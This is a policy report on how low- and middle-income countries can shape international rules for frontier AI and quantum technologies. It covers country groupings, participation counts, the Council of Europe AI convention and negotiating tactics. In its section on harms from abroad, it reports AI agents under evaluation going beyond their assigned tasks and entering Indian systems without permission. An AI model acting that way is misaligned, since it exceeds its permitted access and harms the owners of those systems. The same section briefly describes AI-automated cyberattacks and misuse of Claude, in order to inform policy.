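# How low- and middle-income countries can take part in governing frontier AI and quantum technologies

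## The technologies, the countries and the rules so far

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on them. Quantum technologies are computers, communication systems and sensors that depend on controlling quantum states, such as those of single atoms or particles of light. A handful of countries build the leading examples of both, but these technologies also affect other countries. A hospital in Ghana may run software based on an American model, and a bank in Bangladesh relies on encryption that a large enough quantum computer could break.

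Governments and companies have been writing international rules for AI since about 2019, and are writing rules for quantum technologies more slowly. Few countries have had much influence on them. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox in which hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and sets of principles exist, but only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones.

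### Frontier AI and its makers

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) compares several definitions of a frontier model and finds that none is generally accepted. Most definitions compare a model with its rivals. The commitments that AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a looser definition that includes any model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also allows a lag of up to a year, and covers whole systems as well as models alone. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends the term to agents, groups of cooperating agents and robots, and sets no fixed size threshold.

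Lawmakers have preferred a numerical threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. A United States executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU threshold.

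Compute is only a proxy for capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, first identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier capability while staying under the limit. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more computing power when the model is answering instead of when it is learning. Neither the European nor the American rule covers this last use of computing power. A government that copies 10<sup>25</sup> into its own law should probably also give its regulator the power to change the figure.

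The choice of definition affects which countries count as frontier powers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the top of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. China would have had no frontier model in that period under a strict reading of the Seoul wording, but its best models would usually qualify under a twelve-month test.

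In late 2026 the leading AI developers are American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese companies some months behind. The gap is much wider in investment than in performance. The Next Web (2026) reported private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 against $12.4 billion in China, and a US lead in model performance of under three percentage points. The investment figures leave out state funding, so they understate what China spends. American companies released 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese companies released 30, twice as many as they had the year before.

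Hardware is even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Countries that don't build frontier models can still run strong open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can use and adapt them. In October 2026 the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* places it six to seven months behind the best closed models. The short gap helps a ministry that wants a model under its own control, but it also means that restricting access to a closed model may delay the spread of a dangerous skill by only about half a year.

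### Quantum computing, communication and sensing

An ordinary computer works with bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer works with qubits, and describing the joint state of *n* qubits takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers, called amplitudes, or about 10<sup>15</sup> for 50 qubits. Measuring the qubits yields just *n* ordinary bits, at random, with odds set by the amplitudes, so the machine can't simply test every answer at once and select the best. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do this for a limited set of problems, such as simulating molecules and factoring large numbers.

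Qubits are also error-prone. Error correction addresses this by spreading one dependable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. According to *Quantum Computing and the G-77*, a February 2024 study for a University of Amsterdam research group, a fault-tolerant machine big enough for commercial use was still years away. In December 2024 Google showed with its Willow chip that the error rate of a logical qubit falls as the number of physical qubits behind it grows, a condition for building larger machines. IBM aims to build a large fault-tolerant computer by 2029. Customers can already rent time on quantum computers over the internet, but today's machines are mostly used for research and training.

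Quantum communication sends information in quantum states, usually those of single photons. Its most developed use is quantum key distribution, in which two parties create a shared secret key from a stream of photons. Measuring a photon disturbs it, so an eavesdropper leaves errors that the two parties can detect. They then use the key to encrypt their messages and send them over an ordinary line. Companies sell the equipment, and China built Micius, the first satellite that could distribute keys this way. Distance limits the method because optical fibre absorbs photons and no amplifier can copy an unknown quantum state. Long land routes therefore depend on relay stations whose operators the users must trust. Networks that would link distant quantum computers are still experimental.

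Quantum sensing uses that fragility, because a state that is easy to disturb makes a good detector. It is the most mature of the three fields, though some of its uses are further along than others. Atomic clocks have flown on navigation satellites for decades. Instruments that use atoms to measure gravity are sold in small numbers for surveying what lies underground, while quantum navigation without satellite signals is still in field trials.

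Access to quantum computers is as unequal as access to AI chips. *Quantum Computing and the G-77* found that three members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, were building their own machines: China, India and Singapore. China had committed $15.3 billion of public money to quantum technologies, and India had committed $730 million for 2023 to 2031. The United Arab Emirates was the only member that may have been buying a machine through a foreign partner. Other members with quantum programmes mostly rented time from foreign companies, and South Africa had decided to concentrate on software because it could not match the capital that hardware needs. A country that rents can suddenly lose access if the supplier's government changes its export rules.

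### Four ways of grouping countries

Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) are those below the World Bank's high-income threshold. The Bank sorts countries every July by gross national income (GNI) per person in the previous year, in US dollars, with exchange-rate swings smoothed out. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the limits that apply until the end of June 2027:

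| Group | GNI per person in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Low income | $1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle income | $1,176 to $4,635 |
| Upper-middle income | $4,636 to $14,375 |
| High income | more than $14,375 |

The first three groups together are the LMICs. The measure is useful because it is public and regularly updated, but it covers only income. In July 2026 six countries moved up a group and none moved down. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) attributes two of the six moves largely to revised statistics. Jordan's statisticians found that its economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Togo's census cut the population estimate by 11.7%, which raised estimated income per head.

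China is close to leaving the LMIC group. According to Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group*, its GNI per person was $14,230, just $145, or about 1%, below the high-income threshold. China therefore remains an upper-middle-income country, and so an LMIC, until at least July 2027. It may well become a high-income country then, depending on growth, the exchange rate and the new threshold. In the meantime, including China greatly changes what any statistic about "LMICs and AI" means, so it helps to check whether China is counted.

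Developing countries founded the Group of 77 (G77) in 1964 to negotiate jointly on economic questions at the United Nations. It now has 134 members, and its chair rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Income does not decide membership. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Uruguay (the chair for 2026) are high-income members, while Türkiye is an LMIC and does not belong. The group lists China as a member, but China regards itself as a partner, so the group issues joint statements as "the Group of 77 and China".

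The "Global South" has no membership list. UN Trade and Development uses the term for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, most of Asia, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. Governments compete over the label. *One Label, Two Languages and Three Fronts* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that a Chinese government paper of June 2026 declared that China would always belong to the Global South. It also reports that India has left China out of its summits for the group.

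The term "Global Majority" first referred to people and now also refers to countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) applies it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation and whose communities have been treated as ethnic minorities. The term draws attention to history and power but is hard to use for counting votes.

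India, Brazil and China compare as follows. The income groups for India and Brazil are from ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a reprint of the Bank's list. It leaves out the six July changes, but none of them concerns these three countries.

| Country | Income group | G77 | Global South | Global Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Lower-middle | Member | Yes, and hosts summits in its name | Yes |
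| Brazil | Upper-middle | Member | Yes | Yes |
| China | Upper-middle, just below the line | On the list, but acts as a partner | Claims membership; India leaves it out | Yes, though a leading AI power |

### Kinds of international rule

Five kinds of rule matter most for these technologies, and they differ in who gets to write them.

| Kind | Who can make it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
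| Treaty | States, by negotiating and ratifying | States that ratify | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, open also to countries outside Europe |
| Soft law | States, usually through an international organisation | Nobody legally | Global Digital Compact, the 2024 United Nations agreement on digital cooperation |
| Technical standard | Expert committees, often with delegates from national standards bodies | Nobody, until a law or a contract requires it | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI systems |
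| Export control | Any government with suppliers under its jurisdiction | Exporters, and often foreign resellers | US controls on quantum computers, September 2024 |
| Company policy | A single developer | That developer, which can rewrite it | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |

National laws can also affect other countries. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and other governments borrow from it, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Okolo and Raji report that critics worry the borrowed rules do not suit many developing countries' economies or their capacity to enforce them.

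An LMIC government can vote on a United Nations text and send delegates to a standards committee. It has no formal say over another country's export controls or a company's policies, which may affect it sooner. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability levels at which the company must tighten its security and release controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that these policies, like the compute thresholds in law, cover what developers must do and barely address who may use the resulting models. Who may use them is the more pressing question for a country that builds none.

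Most multilateral activity on AI has been in soft law, which matters even though it is not binding. Natorski argues that states keep the decisive role in setting its agenda and negotiating it, however many companies and campaign groups take part. Soft law can also lead to binding rules. Okolo and Raji see the African Union's non-binding AI strategy as groundwork for a binding regional instrument.

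### Chronology, 2019 to December 2026

- **May 2019:** The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopts the first intergovernmental principles on AI.
- **June 2019:** The G20, which includes Brazil, China and India, endorses principles drawn from the OECD's.
- **June 2020:** India and Mexico are among the founders of the Global Partnership on AI.
- **November 2021:** UNESCO's member states adopt a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
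- **February 2023:** A summit in The Hague issues a call to action on military AI.
- **November 2023:** Brazil, China and India join the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- **January 2024:** The standards bodies ISO and IEC launch a joint committee on quantum technologies.
- **March 2024:** The United Nations General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI for sustainable development.
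- **May 2024:** AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- **June 2024:** The General Assembly proclaims 2025 the International Year of Quantum Science and Technology.
- **July 2024:** The African Union releases its continental AI strategy.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **August 2024:** The US standards agency NIST publishes its first three finished standards for encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum attack.
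- **September 2024:** The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- **September 2024:** The United States imposes export controls on quantum computers.
- **September 2024:** United Nations members adopt the Global Digital Compact, with a review due in September 2027.
- **February 2025:** France and India co-chair the AI Action Summit in Paris; the United States and Britain decline to sign its declaration.
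- **April 2025:** A summit in Kigali produces the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence.
- **August 2025:** The General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- **July 2026:** Founding members sign the agreement for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.
- **December 2026:** Uruguay's year as G77 chair ends; Rwanda is next, for the year of the Compact's review.

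## How to tell whether international rules are inclusive

A list of signatories shows only which governments accepted a text. Five tests, which apply to both AI and quantum agreements, cover who wrote the text, who could have blocked it and who gains from it.

| Test | Evidence of a pass | Evidence of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the country in the room? | Its delegates are on the participant lists of the drafting meetings | It receives the text when the text is finished |
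| Does it help set the agenda? | It holds an office, or it proposed a topic or clause that survived | Other states fixed the mandate before it arrived, and none of its proposals survived |
| Does it have a vote or a veto? | The rules of procedure give it a vote, or require a consensus that includes it | It attends as an observer |
| Does it have the expertise to use its place? | The same specialists attend each meeting and send written amendments | It sends a different generalist each time, or nobody, because it can't pay for the trip |
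| Does it share in the benefits? | It gets money, training, access or enforceable protection, with a named funder and a date | The text only "encourages" others to help |

The expertise test is the hardest for outsiders to apply, because a participant list shows each delegate's name and ministry but not their expertise. A country can fail one test and pass another. For example, it may never see a draft but still receive money from the fund the agreement creates.

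Okolo and Raji give most weight to who sets the agenda. They argue that Global Majority countries need a significant role in starting agreements, and that being on the sidelines or signing a finished agreement is not inclusion. The Paris summit of February 2025 partly met this standard. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that India and the African Union shaped the summit's outcomes, although more than 100 countries still had no meaningful voice in AI governance.

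Some companies now gain access to high-level international meetings more easily than most states do. When France hosted the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, in June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the executives discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch.

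### What the participation counts measure

The best-known count is in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body chose seven initiatives from outside the United Nations:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit (2023)
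- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)

A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant document, and membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough by itself. In September 2024, seven of the 193 UN member states were parties to all seven initiatives and 118 were parties to none. The gap between regions was very wide:

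| UN regional group | Member states | Parties to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

Chesterman (2026), who was the advisory body's principal researcher, points out in *Architecture Without an Architect* that the seven countries with a full score are the members of the G7. No other country could have scored seven, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. Two countries outside the G7 were parties to six, so the one they missed must be that statement. Without it, nine countries would have had a full score. The figure of 118 would not change, so it is more robust.

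The advisory body's count of 118 countries depends on its decision to leave out regional agreements, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so counting either would have cut the figure to zero. The figure therefore measures exclusion from the smaller groups where much of the early rule-making happened.

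A score above zero may also mean very little. Peru adheres to the OECD's principles without being a member of the OECD, and that alone would have kept it out of the 118 countries that score zero. The count also treats a seat in the Council of Europe's drafting group as participation, so Mexico gets credit for a convention it has never signed.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), introduced by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, covers 40 countries and five government commitments from 2023 and 2024. Four are the Bletchley and Seoul statements and two documents on military AI, and the fifth is attendance at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In February 2025 six countries had all five: Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

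Every country with more than two was high-income. China, India, Indonesia and Türkiye had two each, and Brazil and Mexico had one each. South Africa, the only African country in the sample, had none. The sample contains no low-income countries and leaves out Kenya, a founding member of the network of safety institutes.

Both counts apply almost entirely to the first test, and neither distinguishes a country that was not invited from one that chose to stay away. A similar count for the Paris declaration would record the United States and Britain as absent.

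Participation has widened since 2024, mostly through initiatives that the UN's method would not count. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration of April 2025, but the method excludes regional texts. It also excludes UN initiatives, such as the new Global Dialogue, which is open to every member state.

### The case for including more countries

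Four premises support inclusion, and each of them supports a different test.

Legitimacy rests on the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Without that say, AI's impacts "risk being imposed on most people", according to a UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. This is an argument for giving states a vote. One objection is that votes between states miss the most important decisions. Chesterman argues that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. But states still control markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, so a vote on joint rules can affect companies indirectly. A single small market has little leverage over them, and a regional bloc has more. A harder problem is that a government's seat gives its people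 a say only if the government answers to them, so the same idea supports seats for independent groups as well as for ministries.

The second premise is that rules with gaps in coverage do not work. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that favours a UN-centred system, argues in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that a regulatory gap in any single country could grow into a global risk. The UN advisory body adds that wide coverage helps prevent a race to the bottom on safety and handle incidents that span several jurisdictions.

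Whether international rules need low- and middle-income countries to take part depends on the risk. Rules in the United States and China would cover nearly all of the danger from how companies train frontier models, so Bangladesh's signature would add little. But an attacker can misuse an open-weight model from any country, and the police and regulators there have to cooperate. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, the risk of misuse is large enough to justify including these countries.

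Outsiders also miss things that local people know. Okolo and Raji note that systems trained on Western data often fail in other conditions, and their account of the African Union's AI strategy shows what different drafters can add. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, while the African strategy sorts risks by the harm they could do to African societies and includes electronic waste, the water that data centres use and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Drafters can collect such knowledge through a consultation without giving anyone a vote, but those who run the consultation choose the questions and decide which answers to keep. Local knowledge is therefore a reason to give low- and middle-income countries a share in setting the agenda, and money to send people who have that knowledge.

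Politicians in developing countries are likely to care most about the fourth premise, fair distribution. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, warns that AI could concentrate power in a few countries and companies, and argues that coordinated oversight is critical to sharing its benefits fairly. Inclusion lets poorer countries ask for a share of those benefits, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will pay for it. The UN advisory body recommended a capacity development network and a global fund for AI. Every state was represented when UN members took up the subject in September 2024, but Chesterman writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

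### The case for starting with the countries that build AI

One argument for a small group is that it can agree faster. The World Internet Conference says negotiations take years, while AI systems change every month or even every week. According to Chesterman, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas draws on the history of arms control and accepts that small groups of like-minded states may have to agree on a norm before others join.

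AI agreements so far give this argument mixed support. The Council of Europe's drafting group had 57 states, most of them rich and European. Preparatory work on its binding treaty began in 2019, and the treaty was still not in force in October 2026. The non-binding Africa Declaration came out of a single summit with 49 endorsements. These are only two cases, but they suggest that making an agreement binding delays it more than adding countries does.

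Secrecy is a better argument for limiting how many countries take part. Checking whether a developer obeys a safety rule may require inspecting the model. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Neither country would be any more willing to open its models to 193 governments.

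This is a good reason to keep inspection teams small, but not to exclude other countries from writing the rule. The obstacle that Chatham House describes would remain even if only China and the United States were negotiating. Many countries could agree on what inspectors should look for and receive their conclusions without seeing the weights.

The third worry is that a text everyone can accept will contain only weak obligations. The Council of Europe convention does contain a weak compromise. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* reports that the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly criticised the draft for covering companies less fully than public authorities. But LMICs from outside the Council can hardly have caused this weakness, because they made up only a handful of the 57 states and had no vote.

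The countries that build AI have not set a higher standard on their own either. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, concludes that every major power chose innovation over accountability in 2025. The G7 has a voluntary reporting framework for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process. According to Brookings, officials updated it in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts a month later did not mention it.

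### The five tests applied to the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries that join must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's list of main duties includes giving people enough information to challenge a decision made with AI, a way to complain, and notice when they are dealing with a machine.

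In July 2025, Okolo and Raji found that the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 16 signatories, none of them a Global Majority country. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories, including Uruguay, which signed on 2 September 2025. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru also took part in the drafting but had not signed.

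The European Union was the only party to have ratified the Council of Europe convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the treaty's page also lists no other. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the convention before it takes effect (Council of Europe, 2024). Because the European Union is not a member state, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states.

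Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, North Macedonia and Ukraine are LMICs and have signed, but the usual lists of the Global Majority don't include them. All seven belong to the Council of Europe. Uruguay is a high-income country, and no LMIC from outside the Council has signed.

Those seven took part in the drafting by right, as members. The five Latin American states took part by invitation or as observers, but no African country is on the Council's list of drafters. States that took part can sign the treaty now. Any other non-member has to wait until it is in force and then, as Council of Europe (2025) explains, normally request an invitation in writing, which needs the consent of every party. Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana later joined the committee as observers, but they are not among the listed drafters, so they would have to take this route.

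Non-members had little influence over the agenda, because the Council's Committee of Ministers, on which only member states sit, set the subject in 2021. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), the drafting committee's terms of reference, called for a legal framework that was based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and would also favour innovation, but did not cover access to computing power. The officers named on the committee's page, Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, all come from member states, including two LMICs, Georgia and Türkiye. The committee elected them in September 2024, after it had finished the treaty, so the list is only indirect evidence of who steered the drafting. The meeting reports would be better evidence if they show a proposal from Mexico or Peru that reached the final text.

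Under the terms of reference, each member state had one vote and observers, including Mexico and the United States, had none. The other drafters still had an obvious reason to want the United States to sign, which suggests that a vote is not the only source of influence. A country that ratifies can veto amendments and the admission of outsiders, since both require every party's consent. Any amendment it proposes also needs the Committee of Ministers' approval.

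The rules on expenses made it harder for the countries with the furthest to travel to bring experts. The Council paid for one delegate from each member state, such as Georgia, but for none from observer states, such as Peru. The committee met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024, for 33 days in all, so Peru would have had to pay for ten long-haul trips to send a specialist to every meeting. The committee's page links to participant lists, which would show who attended throughout.

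The convention offers few benefits to a country that mainly uses AI developed elsewhere. It has no fund and only encourages parties to help states outside it, yet it requires parties that don't belong to the Council to contribute to the cost of monitoring. Each party can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies, as the European Union and Norway have declared they will, or to take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, so a company could train and test a frontier model for months before the convention applied to it, even if the company's home country had ratified.

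## Setting a national position and finding allies

The Council of Europe's member states had already fixed the subject of its convention by the time Mexico and Peru joined the drafting. A government that wants to influence the next agreement needs to know what it wants before the subject is fixed. A ministry can prepare by listing the harms that could reach the country from abroad, mapping the country's dependence on foreign suppliers, ranking its aims, choosing what to give up and naming one person to speak for the country.

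### Harms that arrive from abroad

AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 hurt many countries that build no frontier models. In August a Chinese engineer published Artex, free software that connects to almost any large language model and automates most of the work of breaking into a network. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

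Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The engineer had withdrawn Artex by then, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that copies and a commercial version kept spreading, and that attackers mostly ran them on inexpensive Chinese models.

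In India, attackers made unauthorised payments through banks and through companies that handle government-linked payments. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, warned that in one campaign AI tools had cut the time between break-in and damage from days to a few hours (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). CERT-In has not published the total loss or named the attackers.

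From 17 October, a group that the security company CrowdStrike links to the Chinese state used Artex against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries in Latin America and Asia (The Hacker News, *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide*, 2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside only nine of these organisations, but a ministry that writes down its minimum terms should still assume that another government may try to read them.

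The evidence for Africa is older and mostly concerns fraud. INTERPOL (2026) surveyed 36 African countries and linked AI to 55% of reported cybercrime. Losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. These figures cover only reported crime and were published in August, before the autumn attacks.

A list of harms is most useful for negotiating if it also records who abroad could have prevented each one. The autumn cases point to different people:

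- **Theft with copied software and an open-weight model.** Nobody can recall either of them. Police in other countries can preserve evidence and make arrests.
- **Misuse of a closed model.** The developer can detect it and close the account. Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) describes a report by Anthropic on the use of its model Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns, with case studies that included Kenya, Mali and Sudan.
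- **Test agents that get loose.** CERT-In also disclosed that AI agents under research and evaluation had gone beyond their assigned tasks and entered Indian systems without permission. The developer and its home government could both act on this.
- **Spying by another state.** Only that state can stop it, and it will probably deny responsibility.

The third case is probably the best subject for an international rule, because an identifiable company could be made to report the incident and pay for the damage. For most of the others, defence at home would achieve more than a treaty. The British agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) argues that the gap is one of readiness.

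### Mapping dependence on foreign suppliers

A ministry also needs to know which of its services would stop if a foreign company or government withdrew a technology they depend on. Procurement records show only some of these dependencies, because a local contractor may have built its product on an American or Chinese AI model without telling the ministry.

| Dependence | What to record | Who could cut it off | Possible fallback |
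|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Every public service that uses a foreign model, including through contractors | The developer or its government | An open-weight model on hardware the state controls |
| Chips | Origin, age and expected life of the processors | Governments that control exports | Older chips, or a centre shared with neighbours |
| Cloud services | Where the data is, and which country's law binds the provider | The provider or its government | A second provider under another jurisdiction, with tested backups |
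| Quantum technologies | Rented computer time, and foreign encryption products | The supplier or its government | Research can usually wait; replacing encryption can't |

To be useful, the map also needs to show how long each service could run without its supplier and how long a replacement would take. If switching took nine months, a tax office that could manage for only two days would have a serious problem, while a university that lost its rented quantum computer would be inconvenienced.

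UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023, can supply some of the information. It helps governments apply UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Okolo and Raji describe the Recommendation's ten principles as based on human rights.

A national team answers numerical and open-ended questions about law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. The resulting country report makes recommendations and can show, for example, that a country has a data protection law but no regulator with the staff to enforce it. The work also brings together ministries, universities and independent groups that a negotiator will need later.

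The methodology assesses how ready a country is to use and regulate AI ethically. It does not test what would happen if a particular supplier withdrew, rank a government's aims abroad or cover quantum technologies. A country therefore still has to make its own dependence map, which it can start before finishing the assessment.

### Ranking aims and choosing concessions

An aim belongs in a negotiating brief only if somebody abroad has to act to achieve it. "Better cybersecurity" is too broad, since most of the work is domestic. A country could instead ask foreign developers to warn it within 24 hours of learning that their agents have entered its systems.

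Too many aims will still remain. A government can rank them by how much harm each would prevent, whether the other side could plausibly agree, and what it would cost to carry out. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI industrial policy, but that they can still adopt the technology. This suggests ranking reliable access and training above a national frontier model. Okolo and Raji put internet use in low-income countries at 27% of people, so for the poorest countries cheaper connections may come first and could be worth more than any clause on frontier AI.

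The best concessions are easy for the country to make and matter to the other side. A country with no AI developers gives up almost nothing by accepting strict reporting duties for developers. Restrictions on open-weight models are harder to accept, because the cheap models that attackers used in the autumn are also the most likely fallback for a ministry that loses access to a closed model. A government could accept safety tests before a developer releases a new model's weights but refuse a ban on release, though tests would do nothing about models that are already public.

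The delegation's instructions should also set out which concessions it may make, and in what order. If it asks for a warning within 24 hours, for example, they should state whether it may accept 72 hours and what it should get in return. Otherwise the delegate has to call the capital during the last night of talks, when the other delegations may not wait.

### Who speaks for the country

Foreign ministries usually lead at the United Nations, but the relevant knowledge is in the digital ministry, the central bank, the national standards body and the computer emergency response team. One named person should have written authority over the whole national position, and the same specialists should go to every meeting.

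That person also needs to see bilateral agreements before other ministries sign them, because a health or trade deal can settle a country's position on data before its AI negotiators have met. In December 2025 Kenya signed a health agreement with the United States that included sharing health data, and within days a Kenyan court suspended the data-sharing. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* warns against bilateral negotiation over data, minerals, labour and infrastructure under pressure from the dominant AI powers. It recommends that such cooperation follow domestic law and the African Union's strategy.

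Research ICT Africa also points to a conflict of interest, because many states both regulate AI and deploy it. A digital ministry that has bought a surveillance system is unlikely to propose strict limits on surveillance. Letting the data protection authority and independent groups comment on the brief before the cabinet approves it would partly remedy this.

### What a country can bargain with

Few LMICs have won anything in an AI negotiation by threatening to withhold something, so most of the useful examples come from tax, trade and minerals.

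A majority of countries can vote to create a forum for negotiations and write its mandate, but they can't make the country with the most important companies keep taking part. In November 2023 African states proposed talks on a United Nations tax convention, which would move some tax rule-making away from the OECD. A General Assembly committee approved the proposal by 125 votes to 48, with most rich countries against. The talks went ahead, but the United States withdrew in February 2025. On AI, the G77 used its large membership to influence the design of the UN's Scientific Panel.

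A large market gives a country more leverage over a foreign company than over that company's government. Indonesia banned sales of the iPhone 16 in October 2024 because Apple had not met the country's local content rules, and lifted the ban in early 2025 after Apple promised more investment. India has a far larger population, yet it abolished its tax on foreign companies' online advertising in April 2025 while seeking a trade deal with the United States. Unlike a company, the US government could threaten tariffs on Indian goods.

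China, which is an LMIC only by income, offers the clearest example of minerals influencing technology controls. In October 2025 it announced wide new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks it reached a truce with the United States. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. China dominates both the mining and refining of these metals, so buyers could not quickly find other suppliers. Indonesia's ban on exporting raw nickel, in force since 2020, attracted a great deal of investment in smelters, much of it Chinese. The ban did not give Indonesia a say over technology rules, and there is little sign that Indonesia sought one.

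AI companies want energy and land for data centres, but many countries offer them. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia obtained American approval for large purchases of AI chips in November 2025, but both are rich and offered huge investments along with cheap power. The limits on chip imports that the United States announced in January 2025 still covered Malaysia, an upper-middle-income country with a fast-growing data-centre industry. Washington dropped the rule four months later for its own reasons. A government hosting a data centre has the most influence before construction begins, when it can still write training, local computing time or guaranteed service into the contract.

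The Kenyan case suggests that foreign governments value data. But a country can sell access to a dataset only once if the buyer keeps a copy, and buyers can usually find substitutes for data from one mid-sized country. Data in a language or on a disease that few others have recorded is worth more. A country that lends its data for a stated purpose, on servers it controls, keeps some influence for the next negotiation.

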